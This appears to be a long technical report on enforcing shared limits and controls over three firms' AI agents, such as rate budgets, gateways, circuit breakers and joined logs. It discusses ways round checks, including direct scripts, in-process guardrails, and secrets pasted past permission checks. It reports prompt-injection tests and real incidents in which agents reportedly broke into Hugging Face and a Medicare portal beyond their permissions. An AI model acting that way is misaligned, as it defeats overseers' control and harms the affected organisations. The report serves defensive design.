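Database engineers had already found a way round this drawback. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) describes the bounded counter, which gives each copy of a database a share of the total permitted deductions. Each copy can use its share without consulting the others, and copies can pass unused deductions to one another.

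Each firm in the claims chain starts the hour with 100 calls. The hospital needs 180, the processor 60 and the insurer 30, so the processor can pass on 40 calls and the insurer 70.

| Step | Hospital | Processor | Insurer | In transit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the hour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| The processor sends 40 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 300 |
| The hospital receives 40 | 140 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
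| The insurer sends 70 | 140 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 300 |
| The hospital receives 70 | 210 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 300 |

The firms can now make all 270 calls, and the hospital has 30 left over. With fixed allowances, they could have made only 190.

The total stays within 300 because each sender deducts the calls before it sends them. If the processor's message gets lost, 40 calls go unused but the rule holds. If the hospital added the 40 before the processor deducted them, the firms could briefly make 340 calls. Each transfer also needs its own number so the hospital doesn't add the same 40 twice if a message arrives twice.

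At the start of the hour, nobody knows that the hospital will need 180 calls. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes copies that exchange rights in the background as demand develops. A copy that runs low requests half the difference between its rights and those of a better-supplied copy, which never gives away more than half of what it has. If the hospital had 20 calls left and the insurer had 90, the hospital would request 35. If a copy runs out anyway, its program can wait for more rights or abandon the operation. The firms' agreement should make these transfers automatic, because a firm that might need its calls later in the hour has a reason to keep them.

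The agreement must also say when allowances expire. If the count resets on the hour, unused calls must lapse, or the firms could carry them over and exceed 300 in the next hour. Under a rolling window, a used call can become available again after 60 minutes.

### When nobody knows whether a call went through

Suppose the hospital's agent calls the registry and gets no reply. The registry may never have received the call, or its reply may have been lost. If the hospital's program puts the call back into the allowance after 30 seconds, the agent can use it again while the first call is still on its way.

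Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, work through this failure with two agents and a budget of two payments. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends its payment but gets no reply, so A's controller returns A's allowance to the budget and B spends it. Then A's payment goes through. The agents have now made three payments from a budget of two, although the allowances added up correctly throughout.

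Their remedy is that the passing of time never frees a unit. It stays charged until the receiving service confirms what happened, or until someone writes it off for good. Every unit is then always in one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + used + written off = issued

Halfway through the hour, the claims chain might have 150 calls available, 10 in transit, 5 reserved, 3 uncertain and 132 used, still 300 in total. The three uncertain calls may never have reached the registry, but the firms can't reuse them until they know whether the registry received them.

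Zhu and Wang prove that this accounting keeps usage within the limit despite crashes, repeated messages and broken connections. They also checked small cases exhaustively and deliberately crashed a two-process test system at awkward moments. Their tests detected a faulty version that returned units after a timeout. They didn't test the method in production, and the proofs assume that a gateway checks every action the budget covers.

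### Why the registry has to refuse

That assumption matters for any version of the rate rule. An engineer at the processor who has the registry's address and a working login can write a script that calls the registry directly. A central counter might then read 270 when the registry has answered 350 calls. Allowances fail in the same way unless the registry itself refuses every call that comes without one.

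One way to do this is to number the units from 1 to 300 each hour. Each call carries one number, signed by its holder, and the registry accepts each number once. Suppose the processor signs 40 of its numbers over to the hospital but then uses them itself. The registry still accepts only 300 calls. The hospital finds its numbers already used, and the signatures show who used them. The registry therefore enforces the total even if a firm is dishonest, but the division between the firms depends on their honesty or on a later dispute.

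If the registry has to check every call anyway, it could simply count them.

| | Central counter at a gateway | Transferable allowances | Count at the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | One exchange with the gateway for each call | None until a firm runs short | None |
| Disclosure | The operator learns when each firm calls | Partners learn roughly how many calls each firm can spare | Nothing new, since the registry receives the calls anyway |
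| A firm is cut off from the others or the gateway | It makes no calls, or uncounted ones | It can spend what it holds | No effect while it can reach the registry |
| Demand of 180, 60 and 30 | 270 calls served | 270 served, or 190 if the connection fails before any transfer | 270 served |

When a single registry runs as one system, keeping the count there is the best solution. Allowances are worthwhile if the registry runs as several copies that may lose contact with each other, or if one limit covers several services. Zhu and Wang prove that no design can let both sides of a broken connection keep using a unit that belongs to neither, because neither side can tell whether the other has used it. Two copies of the registry would therefore have to divide the 300 numbers between them, and could transfer them as the firms do.

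### When the check is unreachable

If the shared check breaks down, agents must either stop or continue without it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, requires the system to refuse or postpone an action whenever it can't reach a decision. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) requires the system to refuse only actions with serious consequences when it can't obtain up-to-date information about revocations.

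The second approach suits the claims chain better because the chain's rules protect against different kinds of harm. A restricted file can't be recalled once it reaches the insurer, so the gateway should hold files during an outage. An extra registry call does much less damage, but the firms can still keep working without breaking the rate rule. A central counter could allocate 270 calls an hour, and each firm could reserve 10 more for urgent calls while the counter is down, which would keep the total within 300.

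### Checking before the act or reacting afterwards

A circuit breaker measures a total and slows or halts activity when that total passes a threshold. It is easier to add to an existing system than a check that approves each action in advance, but the actions that trip it have already happened.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and their company accepts a total exposure of $250,000, counting only losses that would remain after cancellations and refunds. A price alert then gives all the agents a reason to buy at once. When the simulation checked only each agent's own limits, the company's exposure exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With 1,000 agents and the same company limit, exposure was 48 times the limit.

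A shared ledger that reserved part of the budget before each purchase kept all 300 runs within the limit. With a circuit breaker that halted the agents when losses reached the limit, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit if the breaker measured them instantly, and at 2.2 times if its information was 50 time steps old. The overrun is roughly the rate of activity multiplied by the delay, so at two registry calls a second, a breaker with minute-old figures lets through 120 extra calls.

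The ledger admitted all the routine purchases made before the alert but only 14 per cent of those in the rush, so it may have refused some good business. It also has to estimate the possible loss from each action in advance. In the simulation, it charged 52 per cent of a purchase's value, a cautious estimate of what the company could lose. If the estimate is wrong, or many purchases fail for the same reason, losses can exceed the limit even though the ledger balances. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler regard this as the main unsolved problem. The rate rule avoids it by counting every call as one.

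Some totals, such as the number of claims the chain submits in an hour, have no agreed limit. A sudden rise may indicate a faulty agent or a busy day. For such cases, Reid and colleagues list multi-tier circuit breakers among the infrastructure controls and compare them with those in stock markets. In the United States, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 index normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening.

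Setting the thresholds is difficult. Suppose the chain submits an average of 200 claims an hour, with a standard deviation of 25 and a roughly normal distribution. A breaker that halts everything when the hourly total passes 250 would stop legitimate work about 16 times in a 30-day month. With a threshold of 275, it would do so about once a month. But if a faulty agent added 50 false claims an hour, the total would pass 275 in only about one hour in six, so the agent would submit roughly 300 false claims on average before the breaker tripped.

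A threshold can also change the behaviour it measures. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. It closed the markets early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended it that week. Investors who expected a halt had a reason to sell before it came. Firms in the claims chain might similarly rush claims through as the total neared a known threshold.

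A transaction delay holds each action for a fixed time before it takes effect. If every payment waits two minutes and the breaker's figures are one minute old, the firms can still cancel the payments that tripped the breaker. The delay is useful only if a person or a program examines the payments during the wait. As with any queued request, the system also has to check again for revocations when the wait ends.

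### Three designs from 2026

Fatmi argues that a check built into a communication protocol can't bind an agent, because the agent may reach the same service another way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one such protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If the registry accepts both MCP requests and ordinary web requests, a check in the MCP software misses the web requests.

Faramesh therefore separates the decision about an action from the route the action takes. It converts each proposal to a standard form, so that "prod" and "production" mean the same thing, and then permits, postpones or refuses it. A permit carries a signature and a fingerprint of that exact action, and the service that carries out the action must reject anything without a permit. The registry has to meet the same condition for the rate rule. Fatmi's argument is sound where a service can be reached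 in several ways, but it doesn't show that a check in a protocol is useless if the protocol is the only way to reach the service.

As specified, Faramesh wouldn't enforce the rate rule across three firms registered as separate tenants. Its decisions about one tenant can't depend on another's actions or state, which protects tenants' privacy but prevents a shared count. The firms would have to register the whole chain as one tenant. Fatmi's implementation notes also recommend updating rate counts only after a permit, which could let two simultaneous calls through when the count is at 299.

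The Sovereign Assurance Boundary keeps credentials away from agents. An agent submits a structured proposal to a component called the airlock, which checks it against policy and current evidence. For riskier actions, the airlock also requires approval from automated reviewers or people. It then signs a certificate. A separate broker holds the credentials and checks that the certificate is still valid and that conditions haven't changed just before carrying out the action.

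If the registry accepted logins only from the broker, the processor's agent could not call it directly. The design by He and Yu requires target systems to accept changes only from the broker. They also warn that separately approved steps can add up to serious harm. But their admission test checks one proposal at a time, so the firms would have to write any limit on a total into the policy.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses another way to bypass a check. It points out that many safety tools run inside the same process as the agent they control. Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents, for instance, offers "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Such a tool can inspect an agent's request, but it can miss what a program started by that request does next. AgentKernel would compare the permitted action with what the program and any processes it starts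 request from the operating system.

AgentKernel could stop the processor's agent from calling the registry through a script, and the agent can't change it. But it would run on the processor's own machine, where the processor's engineers could remove it. Unless attestation shows that AgentKernel is running, the hospital has to trust the processor to keep it in place.

The evidence for the three designs is uneven.

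| Design | What the researchers measured | What they assume or claim |
|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | A median decision time of 2.24 milliseconds on one workstation; none of 10,000 direct calls got past a test service that demanded permits | Real services demand permits too |
| Sovereign Assurance Boundary | 2,500 attempts on one workstation with simulated targets; an unsafe-admission rate of 0.4 per cent | Target systems obey only the broker, and the signing keys stay secret |
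| AgentKernel | No measurements among the listed contributions | Agents can't bypass the boundary, so operators can safely give them more tools |

Fatmi's test of direct calls mainly confirms that a service built to reject calls without permits does so. This result is hard to reconcile with another of Fatmi's figures. In normal operation, 99.93 per cent of attempts were "covered", and by the stated definition the other 0.07 per cent led to actions without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to injected faults and malformed requests.

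### Eight conditions and two architectures

A benchmark of MCP-style systems tested whether a check has to be central at all. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, defines eight conditions that should hold whenever an agent uses a tool:

- A description of a tool or task can't give an agent authority.
- An approval counts only if the agent also has permission for the action.
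- The system works out for itself which resource the action will affect.
- Permissions and data references work only for the caller they belong to.
- A permission covers only the named actions and resources, and ends when it expires or someone revokes it.
- When an agent transfers data through the system's transfer function, the system checks both the source and the destination.
- Every refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
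- An approval is tied to one request and works once.

Liu built two systems that enforce all eight conditions. One is a central runtime that manages every task, and the other divides the checks between a gateway and the services that carry out the actions. Liu ran 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks on both, and on a third system with only ordinary connection controls. Eleven attacks succeeded against the third system, while the two full systems stopped all 18 and completed all 25 tasks. Liu concludes that safety came from enforcing the conditions at controlled entrances, not from centralisation itself.

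Results from tests with live models were consistent with this, although the tests contained few attacks. In 24 simulated office tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol never tried to follow the planted instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did, and without controls it achieved the attacker's goal in four sessions. One control system blocked all seven such calls it made, and the other blocked all three. The controls may also have prevented some useful work. On tasks without an attack, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 19 of 24 without controls, and 16 and 17 with the two systems, but this difference could be due to chance.

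The scores match partly because Liu wrote the conditions, the scripted attacks and both systems, and gave the systems the same permissions. They still show that dividing these checks among several components need not weaken them. In the claims chain, the insurer and the registry could each enforce permissions where requests enter their own systems.

This doesn't extend to the rate rule, because none of the eight conditions concerns a total across participants. A service can judge a permission from facts supplied in advance, but a total changes with every call, wherever the call arrives. Liu also assumes that the software connecting the tools is honest, which Zou and colleagues doubt. The replay protection and records work only within a single process, so the benchmark doesn't show what would happen if three firms' systems lost contact.

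### Outages, attacks and exposure

A shared check that fails can stop everyone's work at once. If each claim has to pass a gateway, a revocation service and an attestation verifier that each work 99.9 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, the chain is down for about 130 minutes in a 30-day month. Backup copies reduce this downtime, but they have to agree on the count. The delay in normal operation matters less. In Liu's tests, the central runtime added about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file, while GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 4.6 seconds for each response.

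The check also attracts attackers. He and Yu acknowledge that the signing keys, the ledger and the broker are high-value targets, and that their security guarantees fail if an attacker takes over any of them. An attacker who steals the airlock's key can authorise actions for every firm, whereas controlling one firm's guardrail gives influence over only that firm's agents. The firms can limit the damage by using separate keys for separate kinds of action, and by having the registry enforce its limit of 300 even on calls that carry a valid permit.

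An operator who handles every firm's requests also learns a great deal about their business. The check doesn't need to carry the files. In Faramesh, it receives a description of the proposed action, and the content travels separately. But a description that names a patient and a procedure is sensitive too, so the firms should use reference numbers instead. They also have to decide who operates the gateway.

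### Checks without the context to judge meaning

The hardest problem is that a check in the path of an action may not correctly interpret what the action means. In Liu's test with real MCP services, an agent read a secret and pasted it as ordinary text into a message to a permitted destination. Both systems let the message through because the agent had permission to read the secret and to write to the destination. In the claims chain, the processor's agent could break the record rule in the same way by pasting a restricted paragraph into an ordinary claim.

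A stricter rule, which blocked outside messages after the agent had read a secret, stopped the leak but also blocked an unrelated note. Giving the agent a reference in place of the secret's text stopped the leak and allowed the note, though it couldn't help if the agent already knew the secret from elsewhere. Every method failed when the secret's label was missing or wrong.

Adding judgement to the check helps only partly. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary scores each proposal to decide how much review it needs, and in the prototype these decisions matched those of human experts 96.8 per cent of the time. The mismatches, about one proposal in 31, could mean too little scrutiny or an unnecessary delay.

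For the record rule, the firms can let the hospital judge how recognisable a patient is, because it knows its patients. The gateway then only has to verify the hospital's signed approval, so it will let the file through even if the hospital's staff misjudge.

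## Agreeing who runs the shared layer and keeping records that can be joined

Every shared control in the claims chain depends on people who could change it. The registry enforces the rate rule only if its owner agrees to count the calls, and the gateway stops restricted files only while its operator leaves the check on. The three firms therefore need to agree on who may change the controls and what happens to a firm that breaks the rules. They also need records that all three can use after a dispute or an accident.

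### What the agreement has to settle

Reid and colleagues assign the agreement several tasks that no gateway can perform. It defines shared terms, sets standards of conduct for agents, and names the arbitrators and the kinds of evidence they will accept. For the claims chain, the agreement also has to settle six practical questions.

| Question | A possible answer | The problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
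| Who may join? | A firm that has proved its legal identity, registered its agents' keys and attested its filter | An expelled firm returns under a new name |
| Who changes the rules? | All three firms together to loosen a rule; any one firm to tighten it, for at most 14 days | One firm blocks the repair of a faulty filter |
| Who runs the gateway? | An outside company that needs all three firms' signatures to relax its settings | One firm relaxes a check that protects the others |
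| Who pays? | Each firm pays a fixed monthly share | A fee for each check rewards firms for avoiding checks |
| What follows a breach? | A warning, extra audits, suspension and finally expulsion | The firms argue about the penalty after the harm |
| How does a firm leave? | It gives 90 days' notice, its partners revoke its keys on the last day, and it keeps its records for later disputes | A former member's agents still have working credentials |

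Changing the rules is probably the hardest of these. If every change needs unanimity, the processor can veto a stricter filter that would cost it money. If two firms can outvote the third, the hospital and the insurer can impose costs that only the processor bears. Letting any firm temporarily tighten a rule solves the urgent cases, but the insurer could abuse this power to hold up claims it doesn't want to pay. The 14-day limit reduces the damage, provided that the insurer can't impose the same restriction again when it expires.

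Choosing the operator raises a similar conflict. The insurer could run the gateway cheaply, but it would then control a check on what it is allowed to receive. A company owned jointly by the members, like the bank-messaging network Swift, avoids favouring one of them but is expensive for three firms. An outside company has less of a stake in individual claims, though it can raise its price once everyone depends on it. The firms should therefore keep their own copies of the rules, keys and logs so they can move to another operator.

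The agreement also has to name a technical format and version. Reid and colleagues warn that members who build their agents with different vendors' tools may be unable to use the same shared infrastructure. They also warn that no institution is clearly responsible for making the vendors' identity systems work together.

### The gain from skipping a check

Suppose the agreed filter costs the processor $4,000 a month in hardware and staff time. Without it, one extra restricted file reaches the insurer each month on average and causes $20,000 of harm. The processor bears $2,000 of this in complaints and lost business, and the hospital and its patients bear the other $18,000.

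The filter is worthwhile for the group because it costs $4,000 and prevents $20,000 of harm, but the processor gains $2,000 a month by switching it off. To deter this, the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection must at least equal that gain, as with the fines in the simulated market. If the hospital has a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering the missing filter, the sanction must be at least $40,000. Attestation that detects the change almost every time would reduce this to little more than $2,000, which matters if the processor is a small firm that couldn't pay a large sanction.

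The firms could instead change who bears the loss. If the processor had to pay for every leak that occurred while it couldn't prove its filter was running, skipping the filter would save it $4,000 and cost it $20,000. This works only for leaks that someone discovers and traces to the processor.

Agents don't avoid such problems on their own. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and others in which groups of language models share a renewable resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. People have sustained real commons for long periods where they had monitoring, enforceable quotas and sanctions that grew with repeated breaches. The claims chain's rate rule has the same structure as the simulated fishery, because one firm's extra calls use up the others' allowance,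 though the two settings otherwise differ greatly.

### Certificates, public logs and the loss of trust

The web has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A certificate authority is a company that checks who controls a website and signs a certificate linking the site's name to a public key. Browsers accept certificates from every authority on their lists, and any of them could traditionally issue a certificate for any site. An authority could save money by skipping its checks, but impostors could then use the resulting certificates to deceive other companies' customers.

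Certificate Transparency made bad certificates easier to find. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority submits it to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours. Chrome rejects newer certificates that lack these promises, so an authority has little to gain by keeping a certificate out of the logs. Website owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates the owners never requested.

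The withdrawal of trust from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, took three years:

- **14 September 2015.** Symantec issued an unrequested certificate for google.com, which Google found in the public logs. Symantec said it was a test. Further checks uncovered 164 more test certificates for 76 real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.
- **1 June 2016.** Google began requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates.
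- **January 2017.** An outside researcher found more unauthorised certificates in the logs. Google later said that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt, while Symantec accepted that only 127 were faulty.
- **September 2017.** Google published its final timetable. Symantec had already agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.
- **April 2018.** Chrome 66 stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016.
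- **October 2018.** Chrome 70 stopped accepting the rest of the certificates from Symantec's old system.

The browser makers stopped accepting the certificates without needing a court order, and an authority can't sell certificates that browsers reject. The insurer has the same kind of power over the processor because it can refuse claims that arrive without the agreed evidence.

Withdrawing trust also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. In October 2018, Mozilla postponed its own final step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites still used the affected certificates. Website owners could buy a replacement from another authority, but if the insurer cuts off the hospital's only claims processor, the hospital may go unpaid for weeks. The firms therefore need a substitute ready before they can credibly threaten expulsion.

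Public logs would be harder to use in the claims chain. Certificates are meant to be public, and the owner of google.com can tell at once that a certificate for its domain is unauthorised. But patient files are secret, and a record that the processor de-identified a file doesn't show whether it did so properly. The certificate system also concentrates power. Google ran the dominant browser and several logs, and in 2017 it launched a certificate authority, so it was enforcing rules against businesses in a market it was entering. An insurer that both ran the gateway and offered claims processing would be in the same position.

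### Contracts, audits and fines in card payments

Payment-card networks rely more on contracts. In 2006, five card companies founded the council that maintains the industry's security standard, PCI DSS, but the companies enforce the standard themselves. Visa has a contract with a merchant's bank, which has a contract with the merchant. If the merchant breaks the rules, Visa charges the bank, and the bank recovers the money from the merchant. After an intrusion at the American retailer Genesco, Visa collected about $13.3 million from two banks. The banks passed the charge on to Genesco, which sued Visa in 2013 to recover the money.

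How closely merchants are checked depends on their size. Under Visa's rules, merchants with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year need a yearly on-site assessment, while many smaller ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Even the full assessment can miss a serious weakness. An outside assessor certified the payment processor Heartland as compliant in 2008, but in January 2009 Heartland disclosed one of the largest thefts of card data up to that time. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March and restored it about two months later, after a new assessment. In January 2010, Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle claims by banks that had issued Visa cards.

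Card networks also move losses to the party that could have prevented them. Since October 2015, a US shop that can't read chip cards has generally had to bear the loss when someone pays with a counterfeit copy of one. Before that, the bank that issued the card usually paid, so the shop had little reason to buy a new terminal.

The claims chain can copy the contracts and the rule about losses. If the insurer pays claims through the processor, it could deduct a fine from the next payment without going to court. A yearly assessment is less suitable, because an engineer can change an agent's prompt in a minute and its model in a day. The harm is also harder to measure than card fraud, which appears on a bank statement as a sum of money. A patient may never learn that the insurer received their psychiatric history, and a refund can't undo the disclosure.

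### Records that can be joined

Sanctions require evidence, and each firm's log covers only what happened on its own systems. Reid and colleagues propose building a common record from the firms' signed logs, with a shared identity system to link the agents named in them.

The organisations' records need a common identifier so that they can be joined. When the hospital's agent starts a task, it can create a random trace identifier, which every later agent copies into its own records and messages. Trace Context, a web standard already used to follow requests through large systems, sets aside 16 bytes for this identifier and 8 bytes for the number of each step. But a program may start a new trace when a request enters its system, and then the two organisations' records no longer match. The agreement therefore has to forbid restarting traces, and the insurer has to refuse requests without a trace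 from the hospital.

The joined record for one claim might look like this:

| Time | What the record states | Signed by | Record that should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Sent file 17 to the processor | Hospital | The processor's record at 10:00:01 |
| 10:00:01 | Received file 17 | Processor | The hospital's record at 10:00:00 |
| 10:04:10 | De-identified file 17 | Processor | None |
| 10:05:00 | Sent the claim to the insurer | Processor | The insurer's record at 10:05:01 |
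| 10:05:01 | Received the claim | Insurer | The processor's record at 10:05:00 |

If the processor deletes its record from 10:05:00, the insurer's record still shows the transfer. The hospital has no trace of it if both delete their records. Only the processor took part in the de-identification, so no other organisation holds a matching record. The processor's signature makes it answerable for its statement that it de-identified the document, but the statement could still be false. The hospital therefore needs other evidence, such as attestation of the de-identification program or a check of the finished document.

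A firm might also rewrite its log after an accident. Its partners can detect this if the firm chains its records with hashes, as a measurement register does for the files that a machine loads, so that changing one old record changes every later hash. The firm could still recompute the whole chain, so it should send its partners a signed copy of the latest hash every five minutes. It can then alter only the records added since the last signed hash without contradicting it. The chain protects records once the firm has written them, but it can't correct a record that was false from the start.

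With one long chain, checking a single record may mean reading thousands of others. Certificate logs avoid this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The operator of a log of 1,000,000 messages can then prove that it includes a particular one by supplying about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes. A dishonest operator could still show the hospital one version of the log and the insurer another, so the two must compare the final hashes they receive.

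### Receipts for single actions

Joined logs are of limited use if the firms describe the same action differently. The processor's agent might submit a claim through an MCP tool, a web form or a script, and each leaves a different kind of record. In *CAVA*, Wang (2026) proposes converting each version of the action into one standard description before anyone approves or records it.

The description C(a) of an action a includes the operation, its target, the systems it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. A program writes these details in a fixed order and computes a fingerprint:

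F(a) = Hash(canon(C(a)))

Approvals and receipts then refer to the fingerprint F(a), much as a permit in Faramesh carries a fingerprint of one exact action. A receipt can also record the decision, the outcome and any errors. An auditor can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the receipt, the approval and the description refer to the same action.

CAVA scored 100 per cent on all nine measures in Wang's tests, which used 384 variants of 96 scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wang wrote the benchmark and works for the company that sells the product. Only 12 variants tested whether CAVA recognised reworded actions, and only 6 tested whether it detected risky patterns. One of the two systems that CAVA beat compared only the literal text of commands, so it could not recognise a reworded action. Wang also gives scores for CAVA with parts missing, but these are expected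 scores and were not measured.

The conversion is the weak point for separate firms. If the processor's software describes "send the claim" as "save a draft", it can produce a valid receipt for the wrong action. Wang also warns that someone could supply a cleaned-up record afterwards, or that a vendor's software could become the only authority on what an action was. The company keeps its full conversion software private, so the three firms would need a converter they can all inspect, or the insurer would have to write its own description of each request and compare it with the processor's. Wang acknowledges that although a receipt proves integrity, an action with a correct receipt can still be a bad decision.

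### Two incidents and the days that passed

Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to trace an agent's actions to the organisation that runs it. The affected organisations had no agreement with the agents' owner like the one in the claims chain.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were the likely source. The attack had therefore been public for four days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. Investigators recovered actions from 9 to 13 July (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*), so the activity had ended before either date.

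Hugging Face could have used a shared trace identifier to find out whom to call during the attack. But an agent acting outside its permitted channels may not attach one, so the agent's owner also needs a complete record of its agents' outgoing traffic to compare with the receiving organisation's log. The owner's records may have gaps. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, warned that the available records didn't capture part of the agents' activity.

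The other incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, which allow the delay to be divided into stages.

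| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the e-mail in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |

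A duty to notify within 72 hours of discovery would have moved the e-mail from 10 September to about 15 August, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days, when neither side had noticed the access. Joined records might have shortened that period, because the portal's log and OpenAI's log each contained one side of the same requests, though somebody would still have had to compare them. The government's inquiry therefore also had to examine why its own systems had missed the access (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

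OpenAI has explained that it meant to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026)). Wanting to wait is understandable, but the claims chain's agreement should guard against it by requiring a short first notice within, say, 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, with the full account to follow. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the e-mail arrived, so each firm should also name a contact who is on duty at all hours.

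Outsiders can't always tell whose AI agents were involved in an incident when the owner doesn't come forward. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes failed attempts by AI agents to break into a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. The research group Transluce reported them on 28 September but couldn't confidently attribute them to a particular company. There may also be more incidents than the public knows about. California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this claim, and the cases weren't necessarily all successful attacks.

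OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify victims of such breaches, and that they would welcome a law requiring it (Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described mandatory reporting as one of the recommendations his government had accepted, but the recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

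### Duties in law and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act already divides duties among the companies that supply and use an AI system, with the heaviest duties applying to high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

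Several of the high-risk duties deal with the same problems as the claims chain's agreement:

- A provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement covers the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt.
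- A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes it substantially or turns another system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.
- The system must be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider has to report to the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and sooner in the gravest cases.

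Separately, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to give documentation to the businesses building on them since August 2025.

The claims chain may fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act lists as high-risk any AI used to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but it doesn't list ordinary claims handling by a private insurer. If the insurer started using the same files to set premiums, the system doing so would probably become high-risk. The Act requires logs but doesn't require separate companies to make their logs joinable, so three firms could each keep six months of records that nobody can match up.

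Official guidance covers a wider range of agents but doesn't bind anyone by itself. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is the first cyber security guidance on AI agents from these five countries, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026), so all three firms are among its intended readers.

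NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* covers risks from a system's components, integrations and downstream use, so it applies to the links between the three firms. The firms could make the guidance binding on themselves by naming it in their agreement, though they would have to turn each recommendation into a condition that someone can check. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) also advises organisations to build defensible records of how they reduced their risks. Signed and joined logs would be better for this than a policy document because they record what the agents did.

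### Legal limits on pooled logs

Data-protection law restricts what the joined logs may contain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection and allows an organisation to process only the personal data its purpose requires, so keeping whole patient files in the log in case of a dispute would be hard to justify. The firms can usually leave the files where they are and put only a reference number, a time, a restriction mark and a hash in the shared record.

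A plain hash may still identify a patient. If patient numbers have ten digits, there are only 10 billion possibilities, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in under a minute and look for a match. Each firm should therefore add a long, secret random value before hashing. The random value also helps with erasure requests, which conflict with a log that nobody can alter. If the firm deletes the file and the random value, the hash remains in the log but nobody can practically connect it with the patient.

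The GDPR also sets the kind of deadline that was missing in the Medicare case. An organisation responsible for personal data generally has to report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it, and a company processing data on its behalf must tell the organisation of a breach without undue delay. These duties apply only to personal data, so an agent that opened aggregate statistics and internal file names would not necessarily trigger them. The agreement should therefore require notice of any unauthorised access.

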